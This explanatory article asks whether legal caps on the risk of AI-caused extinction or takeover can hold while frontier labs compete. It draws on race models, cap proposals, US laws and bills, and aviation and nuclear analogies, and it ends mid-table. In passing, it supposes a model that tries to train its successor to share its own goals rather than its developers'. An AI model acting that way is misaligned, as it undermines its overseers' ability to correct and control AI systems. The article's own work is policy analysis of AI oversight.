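# Can legal caps on catastrophic risk hold while AI developers compete?

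## What would it mean for a risk cap and competition to be compatible?

A risk cap is a legal limit on the probability of catastrophe that an AI developer may create in a stated period. Catastrophe here means human extinction or AI systems irreversibly taking control from people. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026, gives the example of a cap of less than 1 percent a month for each company.

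Such a cap would bind companies that compete with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and each stands to lose customers and revenue if it falls behind. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this the "classic prisoner's dilemma". Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down by itself risks losing the race. In economists' mathematical models of such races, competitors often choose more risk than a cap of 1 percent a month would allow.

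Whether a risk cap is compatible with competition depends on what "compatible" means, and people who argue about AI regulation use the word in at least four different ways.

### Hazard, equilibrium and two kinds of rule

The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe occurs at a given moment, if it has not occurred yet. Actuaries treat death rates in the same way. Monthly hazards add up, and the sum gives the cumulative risk, which is the probability of at least one catastrophe over a whole period:

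cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−summed hazard)

A monthly risk cap can sound much stricter than it is. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out the case of a 1 percent monthly hazard over a year. The hazards sum to 0.12, which gives a cumulative risk of about 11 percent. Over ten years, the same hazard sums to 1.2, and the cumulative risk is 70 percent. It also matters whether the cap applies to each developer or to the whole industry. Three developers that each run at 1 percent a month together create a hazard of 3 percent a month, or a cumulative risk of 30 percent over a year.

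A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone, even if nobody likes the outcome. The racing equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium that developers reach when no rule limits their speed or risk. In Gan's model, for instance, each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. In the racing equilibrium, all labs choose the same share, and no lab would do better by switching to a different one alone.

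Governments can try to move developers away from that point with penalties or hard constraints. A penalty is a fine, tax or liability charge that lowers the payoff of a risky choice, but a developer can still pay it and go ahead. A hard constraint removes every choice above the cap. The AI Futures Project also separates the two in its classification of policies, with taxes and subsidies as one mechanism and absolute maximums as another.

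### Four tests

| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Slackness | Would developers stay under the cap in the racing equilibrium, with no law at all? |
| Feasibility | Does any course of action keep a developer under the cap? |
| Equilibrium | After the law removes every choice above the cap, do the remaining choices contain a Nash equilibrium? |
| Obedience | Would developers comply when breaking the cap would pay? |

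A cap is slack if developers would stay under it anyway, and binding if it forces them to choose less risk than they want. A slack cap passes all four tests. The racing equilibrium already satisfies the cap, and it remains an equilibrium when the riskier options are removed because no developer was choosing them. No developer wants to break the cap either, since by definition none can gain by changing its own choice in equilibrium. A slack cap changes nothing when it takes effect, but it may be useful if the race later speeds up.

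Theorists disagree about how often self-interest alone produces restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop, and find that a higher hazard and faster progress in safety both favour pacing development over racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the size of the catastrophe does not deter players from deploying, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting.

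A cap can also be slack in some months and bind in others. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A 10 percent risk spread evenly over 120 months would be about 0.09 percent a month, less than a tenth of the proposed cap. But the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly. The AI Futures Project thinks that the early stages of a rapid takeoff in AI capability might carry less risk than the later ones. The same cap could then be slack for years and bind tightly in the months that carry most of the risk.

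Feasibility is mainly a matter of engineering. A developer may not be able to comply with the cap just by stopping work. In Gan's model, the hazard comes from training a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows, and from having a model of a given capability in use. Pausing training ends the first danger at once, but the second falls only as safety research adds to what the developer knows. A developer already running a dangerous enough model could therefore exceed the cap even with training paused, unless it also took the model out of use.

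If the law leaves some permitted choices, the equilibrium test is fairly easy to pass. John Nash proved that any game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their options. The analysis is harder if the cap applies to the industry's total, because each developer's permitted choices then depend on what the others do. For example, if two labs share a cap of 1 percent a month and one takes a risk of 0.9 percent, the other may take only 0.1 percent.

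But passing the equilibrium test is little evidence that developers will obey the cap. That test covers only whether a developer could gain by switching to another *permitted* choice, while the obedience test also covers the choices the law prohibits. When a cap is binding, a developer would do better by exceeding it if there were no consequences, so there must be a real penalty for doing so.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with an employee's access who would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf (2026) replied that month, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that bank regulators have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties. Without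 such penalties, a company could still profit from a breach that evaluators had found.

### Different answers to different questions

Much of the disagreement about caps comes from people addressing different tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes a claim about feasibility, writing that with the right choices developers can make the risks of AI "very small". The employees who signed the July petition wrote of "intense competitive pressure" and argued that labs will not slow down one at a time, which bears on slackness. Gan addresses obedience, arguing that a voluntary pledge to go at the pace best for the labs as a group would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

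All three can be right. It may be technically possible to develop AI at low risk, even though no lab will do it unprompted and a promise to do it may collapse. If labs want to go faster than a cap allows, that shows only that the cap is binding, which is the usual reason for passing a law. It doesn't show that the cap is incompatible with competition. Similarly, even with proof that safe development is possible, a legislator would not know whether anyone will choose it.

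Even after this sorting, people give different answers to the feasibility question. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, rejects Amodei's view that operational excellence and a moderate amount of caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Hubinger, who works for Amodei, wrote in September that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project warns that even its own figure of 1 percent a month might be extremely difficult to reach while AI systems are changing fast.

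### Two labs, Fast or Careful

A small example with invented numbers shows how the tests differ. Two labs, A and B, each choose to be Fast or Careful. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The payoffs include whatever weight each lab puts on the danger to itself.

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| A is Fast | 9, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B is Careful, A gets 6 by being Careful and 9 by going Fast. If B goes Fast, A gets 2 by being Careful and 3 by going Fast. A gets more by going Fast in either case, and the same holds for B. Both labs going Fast is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. Each then gets 3, but would get 6 if both were Careful.

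Suppose a Fast lab creates a hazard of 4 percent a month, a Careful lab creates half a percent, and the cap is 1 percent for each lab. The cap binds, because both labs are well above it in the racing equilibrium. It is feasible, because a lab can choose Careful. If the law removes Fast, both labs must choose Careful, which is trivially an equilibrium because neither has another option. But a lab that disobeyed the law by secretly going Fast while its rival stayed Careful would get 9 instead of 6, a gain of 3.

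Suppose that the government leaves Fast available and charges a penalty of 2 for it.

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A is Fast | 7, 2 | 1, 1 |

Going Fast still beats being Careful against a Careful rival, by 7 to 6, but it now loses against a Fast rival, by 1 to 2. This gives two equilibria in which one lab is Fast and the other Careful, and the payoffs don't determine which lab is which. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each lab goes Fast with probability one half, so at least one of them goes Fast three times out of four. In the first two, the penalty stops one lab from racing, but the other accepts the penalty and still runs at four times the cap.

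The outcome depends on the size of the penalty. If it is below 1, both labs go Fast and pay it. If it is between 1 and 3, one lab goes Fast and the other is Careful, as just described. Above 3, Fast is the worse choice whatever the rival does, so both labs are Careful. To set a high enough penalty, the regulator has to know what the labs stand to gain. If the prize for racing alone rises from 9 to 20, the penalty must exceed 14 to keep both labs Careful, and a penalty of 4 would lead one lab to go Fast again.

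Removing the Fast option makes both labs choose Careful whatever the payoffs are, so the regulator does not need to estimate the prize. But the larger prize still increases the gain from secretly breaking the rule, from 3 to 14.

The example assumes that the regulator can tell Fast from Careful, but in practice somebody has to estimate the hazard. The AI Futures Project would have several third-party assessors do this and take a weighted average of their estimates, though it concedes that such judgments are subjective. If the assessors estimate the hazard at 1 percent a month when it is actually 2 percent, a developer can comply for a year and still create a cumulative risk of 21 percent, instead of the 11 percent the cap was meant to allow.

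Both labs also face the same limit, which Gan calls a common rule. If the cap binds only A, B goes Fast and gets 9, while A gets 2, less than the 3 it would get in an open race. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had this case in mind when he said in September 2026, as Axios reported, that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A cap could pass all four tests among American companies and still be open to his objection, because it would not bind Chinese ones.

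Finally, the example assumes that the labs obey the cap. It removes Fast from the payoff table, but a lab under a real law still has the chips and staff to go Fast, and it may not be able to see what its rival is doing. OpenAI described a similar uncertainty in November 2026, with no cap in force. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's statement that it had paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. In the table, lab A is in this position when it chooses Careful without knowing whether it will get 6 or 2.

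## Which caps on AI risk have been proposed or enacted?

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal includes a numerical cap, a method for measuring the risk and a calculation supporting the cap. American states have instead passed laws that require AI developers to disclose how they manage risk. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have used numerical limits for decades, and competing companies work under them.

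### The AI Futures Project's cap

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the government would appoint several independent organisations as risk assessors, and AI companies would have to give them the same access as an employee. Each assessor would estimate the probability that a given company causes an existential catastrophe in a specific period, such as the next month. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and compare it with the legal maximum.

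The assessors have to estimate risk in advance, because a regulator can't learn from past disasters if the first one is unrecoverable. Producing the numerical estimates that a cap needs would be new work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a risk report based on access that companies grant voluntarily, but the report contains no such estimates.

The figure of 1 percent a month comes from a worked example covering the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Assessors in the example expect this period to last 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. They estimate that a risk cap could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while the US stays ahead of China. The Project says this works out to an average of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three leading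 companies.

Whether the calculation works depends on how long the takeoff would last under the cap. The proposal gives a duration only for a takeoff at full speed, 1.5 years. The calculation's footnote is about a different problem, how to define when a takeover becomes irreversible.

A cumulative risk of 40 percent corresponds to a summed hazard of 0.51. Three companies at 1 percent a month add 0.03 each month, so they reach 0.51 after 17 months. The Project's numbers therefore fit a takeoff about as long with the cap as without it. But a cap that makes companies slow down would lengthen the takeoff. The Project estimates elsewhere that the US could gain at most a year or so by slowing its own companies. Adding a year to the original 18 months gives 30 months, and the same monthly limit then allows much more total risk. The table assumes three companies and a constant hazard.

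| Length of takeoff | Hazard per company | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months, no cap | 2.6 percent a month | 75 percent |
| 18 months | 1 percent a month | 42 percent |
| 30 months | 1 percent a month | 59 percent |
| 30 months | 0.57 percent a month | 40 percent |

If the takeoff lasts 30 months, the cap still helps, since the total risk is 59 percent rather than 75, but that is well above the 40 percent target. To meet the target, each company would have to stay below about 0.57 percent a month. Extra time lowers the total risk only if companies use it to reduce the monthly hazard.

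The 1 percent is an average, and the Project would set the legal maximum higher to leave room for the more dangerous later months. If each company ran a 0.5 percent risk a month for nine months and 1.5 percent for the next nine, the average would be 1 percent, but the law would have to allow 1.5 percent. If all three companies used that allowance from the start, the cumulative risk over 18 months would be 56 percent instead of 42. A monthly maximum therefore doesn't hold the total to 42 percent unless the regulator changes it as the takeoff goes on.

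### Why not ration computing power?

The Project also describes a simpler policy that rations computing power (compute). Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for research on making models more capable.

Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. The Project thinks a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and publication reduces the need to make that distinction. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

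The Project nevertheless thinks a well-run risk cap would be better than a fixed quota. A quota gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The Project would rather have the extra time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research.

A quota also gives companies no credit for reducing risk except by going slowly. Suppose a company catches one of its models trying to train the next model to share that model's goals instead of the developers'. The company ought to withdraw the model until it has a fix, and a risk cap would give it a reason to do so, because the assessors would count the model against it. The company would also have a reason to choose safer methods that need ten times as much compute.

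The cap's drawbacks come from its reliance on judgment. An auditor can measure how much compute a company uses for each purpose, but an estimate of the probability of catastrophe is an opinion. The Project expects companies to press assessors for low estimates. It also warns that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes, and nobody could prove that the assessors were biased. Because the cap rewards low risk in the near term, companies may also neglect safety research that takes years to produce results.

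For these reasons the Project puts the cap last in its sequence. The government could start with a temporary pause, then move to compute quotas or a ban on using the newest models for AI research, and introduce the cap once it has competent assessors.

### What the law requires

The frontier AI laws in the United States are state laws. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical incidents and to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and manage severe risks (Tam, *United States*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

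These are duties to disclose and to follow a plan, but a developer still chooses how much risk the plan accepts. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises the state laws for not guaranteeing that a framework meets any standard of adequacy. On that reading, a developer could publish a framework that tolerates a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, follow it and stay within the law.

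CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers the period to June 2026, found that the most demanding state AI bills made little progress, while those that became law matched what the industry was already doing.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to set criteria for which risks are acceptable and not to go ahead with a model that fails them. But each developer writes its own criteria, and the code sets no common maximum probability of harm, so two competitors could both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

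The US federal position is harder to establish because part of it is secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily, but in practice the government seems to do more than advise. ARI's blueprint says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria".

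*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models, and a coalition letter from ARI (2026) urged Trump in September to release them. If the rules set a maximum level of risk, the public can't know what it is. Secrecy would also make a cap less effective at restraining competition, since a lab is more likely to hold back if it can see that its rivals face the same limit.

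### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company commits to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, including threats from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
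- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

None of the four layers limits how much risk a company may take. An auditor would check whether a company's controls work as the company itself intends. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, so one company's clean report may not mean the same as another's. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law.

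The Accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The Accord also doesn't cover companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but wasn't a signatory, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

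The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since set a deadline for one of the commitments, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Who could stop a model?

Two of the Accord's signatories had already published their own ideas for federal law in June, and they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

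OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would conduct the evaluation and recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The blueprint keeps developers liable for severe harms, which is a penalty rather than a hard constraint.

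Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later, which includes options for blocking unsafe models. An agency could act, for example, if the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place. The agency might fine the developer or bar it from deploying more models until the developer fixed the problem.

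This is closer to a risk cap, but Anthropic does not say what probability counts as "significant". It also suggests that the agency might have to rely on the findings it receives rather than its own assessment of the risk, so much would depend on who did the evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. The AI Futures Project's average also limits the effect of any one lenient assessor.

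By November Anthropic had turned its ideas into a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a narrow power to block models. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that a model could soon, and foreseeably, cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

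These numbers describe how bad the harm must be, but a risk cap also needs a number for how likely it is. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 51 people and a model with a 1 in 2 chance both meet the threshold for severity, so the judge would have to decide which of them is too risky.

The proposals also differ in when they apply. OpenAI's evaluation happens before public release, and the powers in Anthropic's framework mostly apply to deployed models. The AI Futures Project's cap covers everything a company does in a given month, including training and internal use. If training is itself dangerous, as in Gan's model, a check before release could come too late. ARI's blueprint would also let the government halt development and internal use through emergency orders. These would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

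The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that most of what OpenAI's regime would need to work does not exist yet. The AI Futures Project's assessors do not exist yet either.

By early December 2026 Congress was considering several bills that would give the government power to stop a developer, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Representative Ted Lieu has a bill on emergency shutdowns (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have another bill (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*).

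| Bill | When the government could stop a developer |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous; models must also meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Before any release of an advanced model that lacks approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | When a model is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a serious incident, by ordering a slowdown or shutdown |
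| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | When training uses at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new department has staff and safety rules |

The Sanders-Casar bill sets a clear limit on compute, at 10²⁵ operations per training run. Anyone can check whether a run exceeds that limit, but the danger from a run of that size may be large or small.

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to a risk cap in its effects. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The government would also write the safety standards, which could in principle include a maximum probability of catastrophe. Hashim and colleagues call the Act the strongest of the three bills they compare, but point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. The AI Futures Project's entire takeoff at full speed also takes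 18 months.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Competing companies already meet much stricter caps in other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to 1 in a billion per flight hour, according to the AI Futures Project. The project acknowledges that its own threshold is "enormously high" by comparison. A month has about 730 hours, so a hazard of 1 percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour. That is nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, even though the event would be far worse than a plane crash.

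Behrens and Özcan describe the equivalent for nuclear power in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects operators to show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation, and that the risk of a large release of radioactive material is below 1 in a million. A hazard of 1 percent a month, or 12 percent a year, is 1,200 times the limit for core damage.

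Some researchers have imagined a similar standard for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. As an illustration, the paper defines unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The AI Futures Project's example allows each company a risk more than a million times as high.

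The gap is so large partly because the AI Futures Project chooses its limit differently. Behrens and Özcan found that regulators in other dangerous industries commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its possible harm and decide what risk is acceptable. The AI Futures Project suggests setting the limit at the level the US could achieve by acting alone while other countries regulate less. Its 1 percent is therefore an estimate of the lowest risk attainable during a race. A cap chosen this way is easier to reconcile with competition, but only because it accepts a lot of risk.

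Aircraft makers and reactor operators can meet their limits partly because engineers can measure how things fail. Engineers measure how often individual parts break and calculate how often several would break at once, rather than testing an aircraft for a billion hours before it goes on sale. Past accidents help them find what they missed. Behrens and Özcan note that several industries introduced limits only after such accidents. For example, US dam safety law followed the failure of the Teton Dam in 1976.

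AI developers have no list of parts with known failure rates from which to estimate risk, and society may not survive an accident that reveals a wrong estimate. Buhl and colleagues write that methods for building AI safety cases are at an early stage, and that nobody yet knows how to reliably show that systems with much more dangerous capabilities are safe.

A safety regime can work without a numerical cap. British nuclear operators must reduce risk until any further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it is worth, and they argue this in a safety case that the regulator reviews. This approach might suit AI better while risk estimates are so poor. But it would let an AI company argue, as it couldn't under a numerical cap, that a slower, safer approach would be disproportionately costly because the company would lose its lead.

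Nuclear operators also need a licence before they can build or run a reactor, and they must prove that it is safe. US law has no comparable licence for frontier AI, and The Standard reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system if Congress passed it. Even so, approval before sale protects people less well in AI than in aviation, because an aircraft can't crash before it is built, but an AI model may be dangerous during training or when only its developer is using it.

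Every nuclear operator in a country must follow the same rules, so none can undercut the others by running a less safe reactor. France's limit on core damage is ten times stricter than the American one, but French and American reactors don't compete for the same customers. AI companies, by contrast, sell worldwide, and a US cap would not by itself bind a developer in China.

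## How much risk does the race produce when nothing limits it?

How much a cap of 1 percent a month would constrain AI developers depends on how much risk they would take without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so the estimates come from mathematical models of races and depend heavily on each modeller's assumptions.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and later models still borrow from theirs. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

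score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose three teams race with e = 1 and µ = 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. A win is worth s, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But a team that matches its rivals already wins a third of the time, and those wins are now 0.01 less likely to be safe, so it loses 0.01 × 1/3. The gain exceeds the loss while s is above 1/3, so teams keep cutting safety until s falls to 1/3.

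The chance of disaster is then 67 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 1/9. If all three had chosen complete safety, each would still have had a one-in-three chance of winning, but with an expected payoff of 1/3.

If the teams all know each other's capabilities, the risk rises to 75 percent. With e = 1, the leading team's safety level can be no higher than its lead over the runner-up, because otherwise the runner-up would cut its own safety and overtake. Among three teams the average lead is 1/4, so the winner's safety also averages 1/4.

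The model produces less risk under other assumptions. If e falls to 0.5, the risk with no information drops from 67 to 33 percent. If µ rises to 3, so that skill counts for far more than cutting corners, the risk drops to zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that firms could lower the stakes by pledging part of the winner's profits to good causes. If firms valued those causes as highly as their own profits, pledging half would cut the full-information risk from 75 to 53 percent.

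A monthly cap is hard to compare with any of these figures, because the model has no time scale and gives only a single probability of disaster for the whole race.

### A race with a calendar

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the same takeoff as in the AI Futures Project's example. Three labs each choose a research share, the fraction of their compute that goes into making models more capable, and keep it fixed throughout the takeoff. At full speed, a lab puts 50 percent of its compute into this research and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. At this speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months.

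In the model, a lab that halves its research share arrives after 22 months instead of 18, a shorter delay than one might expect. Quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace of progress, so halving it slows progress only modestly. Each lab's total compute also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The labs share the danger, since a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. They compete for a contest prize, the extra value that goes to the winner of commercial leadership. Gan divides up the chances of winning it with a logit formula, in which T is the month when a lab completes the takeoff:

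chance that lab 1 wins = exp(−kT₁) / [exp(−kT₁) + exp(−kT₂) + exp(−kT₃)]

The contest sensitivity, k, sets how much an early arrival helps. At k = 0 the winner is random regardless of speed, and at very high values the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan uses 0.075 per month. At that value, a lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive at the same time.

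### What a month of delay is worth

When a lab delays, safety research has more time before each new level of capability. In Gan's model, one year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by nearly two thirds. But the lab also runs a dangerous model for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, V.

At full speed, an extra month lowers the hazard by about 10.8 percentage points through added knowledge and raises it by 2.6 points through longer exposure. The net reduction, V, is 8.3 points, which differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding. V falls as the labs slow down, because each further month removes less hazard.

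A lab racing at full speed still turns down the extra month. Arriving a month later reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent through discounting, since money is worth more sooner. The delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its payoff by another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent.

On the other side, the month removes V from the hazard that this one lab creates. With three equal labs, that is only a third of the industry's hazard, so the lab's own prospects of survival improve by V/3. Delay pays only if V/3 exceeds 2.75 percent, or V exceeds 8.25 percent. Racing labs slow down until V equals that threshold and then stop. For any number of labs, the condition is:

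V = Nr + k(N − 1)p

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and p is the prize share (the contest prize as a fraction of everything the labs stand to gain). With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, k = 0.075 and p = 0.5, Nr is 0.75 percent and the contest adds 7.5 percentage points.

Under a common rule, every lab delays together. Nobody's odds of winning change, and each lab benefits from the whole fall in the industry's hazard. The only cost left is discounting, so the condition becomes:

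V = r

The threshold is then 0.25 percent a month instead of 8.3. When V lies between those two figures, another month of delay would benefit the labs as a group, but no lab would delay on its own.

| | Delay pays if V exceeds | Research share | Length of takeoff | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 percent a month | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| No contest | 0.75 percent a month | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
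| Common rule | 0.25 percent a month | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

In the middle row, each lab still chooses for itself and ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates, but speed no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. The risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest appears to cause nearly all of the risk.

That impression depends on the order in which Gan removes the two incentives. If each lab instead counts all of the hazard from its own research but still competes for the prize, the risk falls to 33 percent. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard acts as if every benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large, so the two incentives multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule.

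If every lab published its capability findings immediately, both incentives would disappear, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would move the whole industry closer to danger. Gan finds that labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, however, labs publish late and leave things out, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

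The 6 percent figure requires a takeoff that lasts almost six years. If the common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47 percent. The rule also maximises the labs' own joint payoff, so it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

### How much of this is assumption?

The 75 percent racing risk is an input to Gan's model, taken from the AI Futures Project's example along with the 18 months and the three companies. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then set k to the value that makes this their best choice. The model can therefore show what incentives would produce such a race and how much a common rule would change it, but not that AI companies are in one.

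No one has measured k, and the results depend heavily on it. If the contest is half as decisive, racing labs put 8 percent of their compute into research and the risk is 49 percent. If it is twice as decisive, they put in 95 percent, the model's maximum, and the risk is 81 percent.

The paper is a November 2026 preprint by a single author, Gan. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all of the output. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the real risk. The labs in the model can't change pace partway through, even if one falls behind or the danger becomes obvious. Their safety spending is also fixed, although Gan finds that when it is set higher, racing labs offset part of the benefit by going faster.

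Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent risk at full speed. The common rule cuts that risk to 3.8 percent. The threshold for racing labs falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, which is still about seven times the threshold under a common rule. The contest matters less, explaining 44 percent of the gap on average.

Gan's model can't explain why labs race if the risk of catastrophe from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8 percent. At 10 percent, V is only 0.63 percent a month when labs spend half their compute on research. That is less than the 0.75 percent needed to justify delay even with no contest, so labs would go faster than Gan assumed whatever the value of k. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give a median chance of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff, which ought to be more dangerous than the average case.

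The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Gan cites median forecasts from the AI Futures Project of 9 to 18 months, so the fit fails for part of that range. If k stays at 0.075 and the takeoff lasts 9 months at normal full speed, labs put 95 percent of their compute into research and finish in 7 months. A shorter takeoff makes the race faster because each month near a dangerous model carries more hazard, which makes delay less attractive.

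### The race against a cap of 1 percent

The table shows the month-by-month hazard for each of three equal labs at full speed, for comparison with a cap of 1 percent a month. Gan does not report these figures, so they are calculated from the paper's equations.

| Month of takeoff | Hazard per lab, 75 percent case | Hazard per lab, 25 percent case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 percent | 0.03 percent |
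| 6 | 0.3 percent | 0.07 percent |
| 11 | 0.8 percent | 0.17 percent |
| 12 | 1.04 percent | 0.21 percent |
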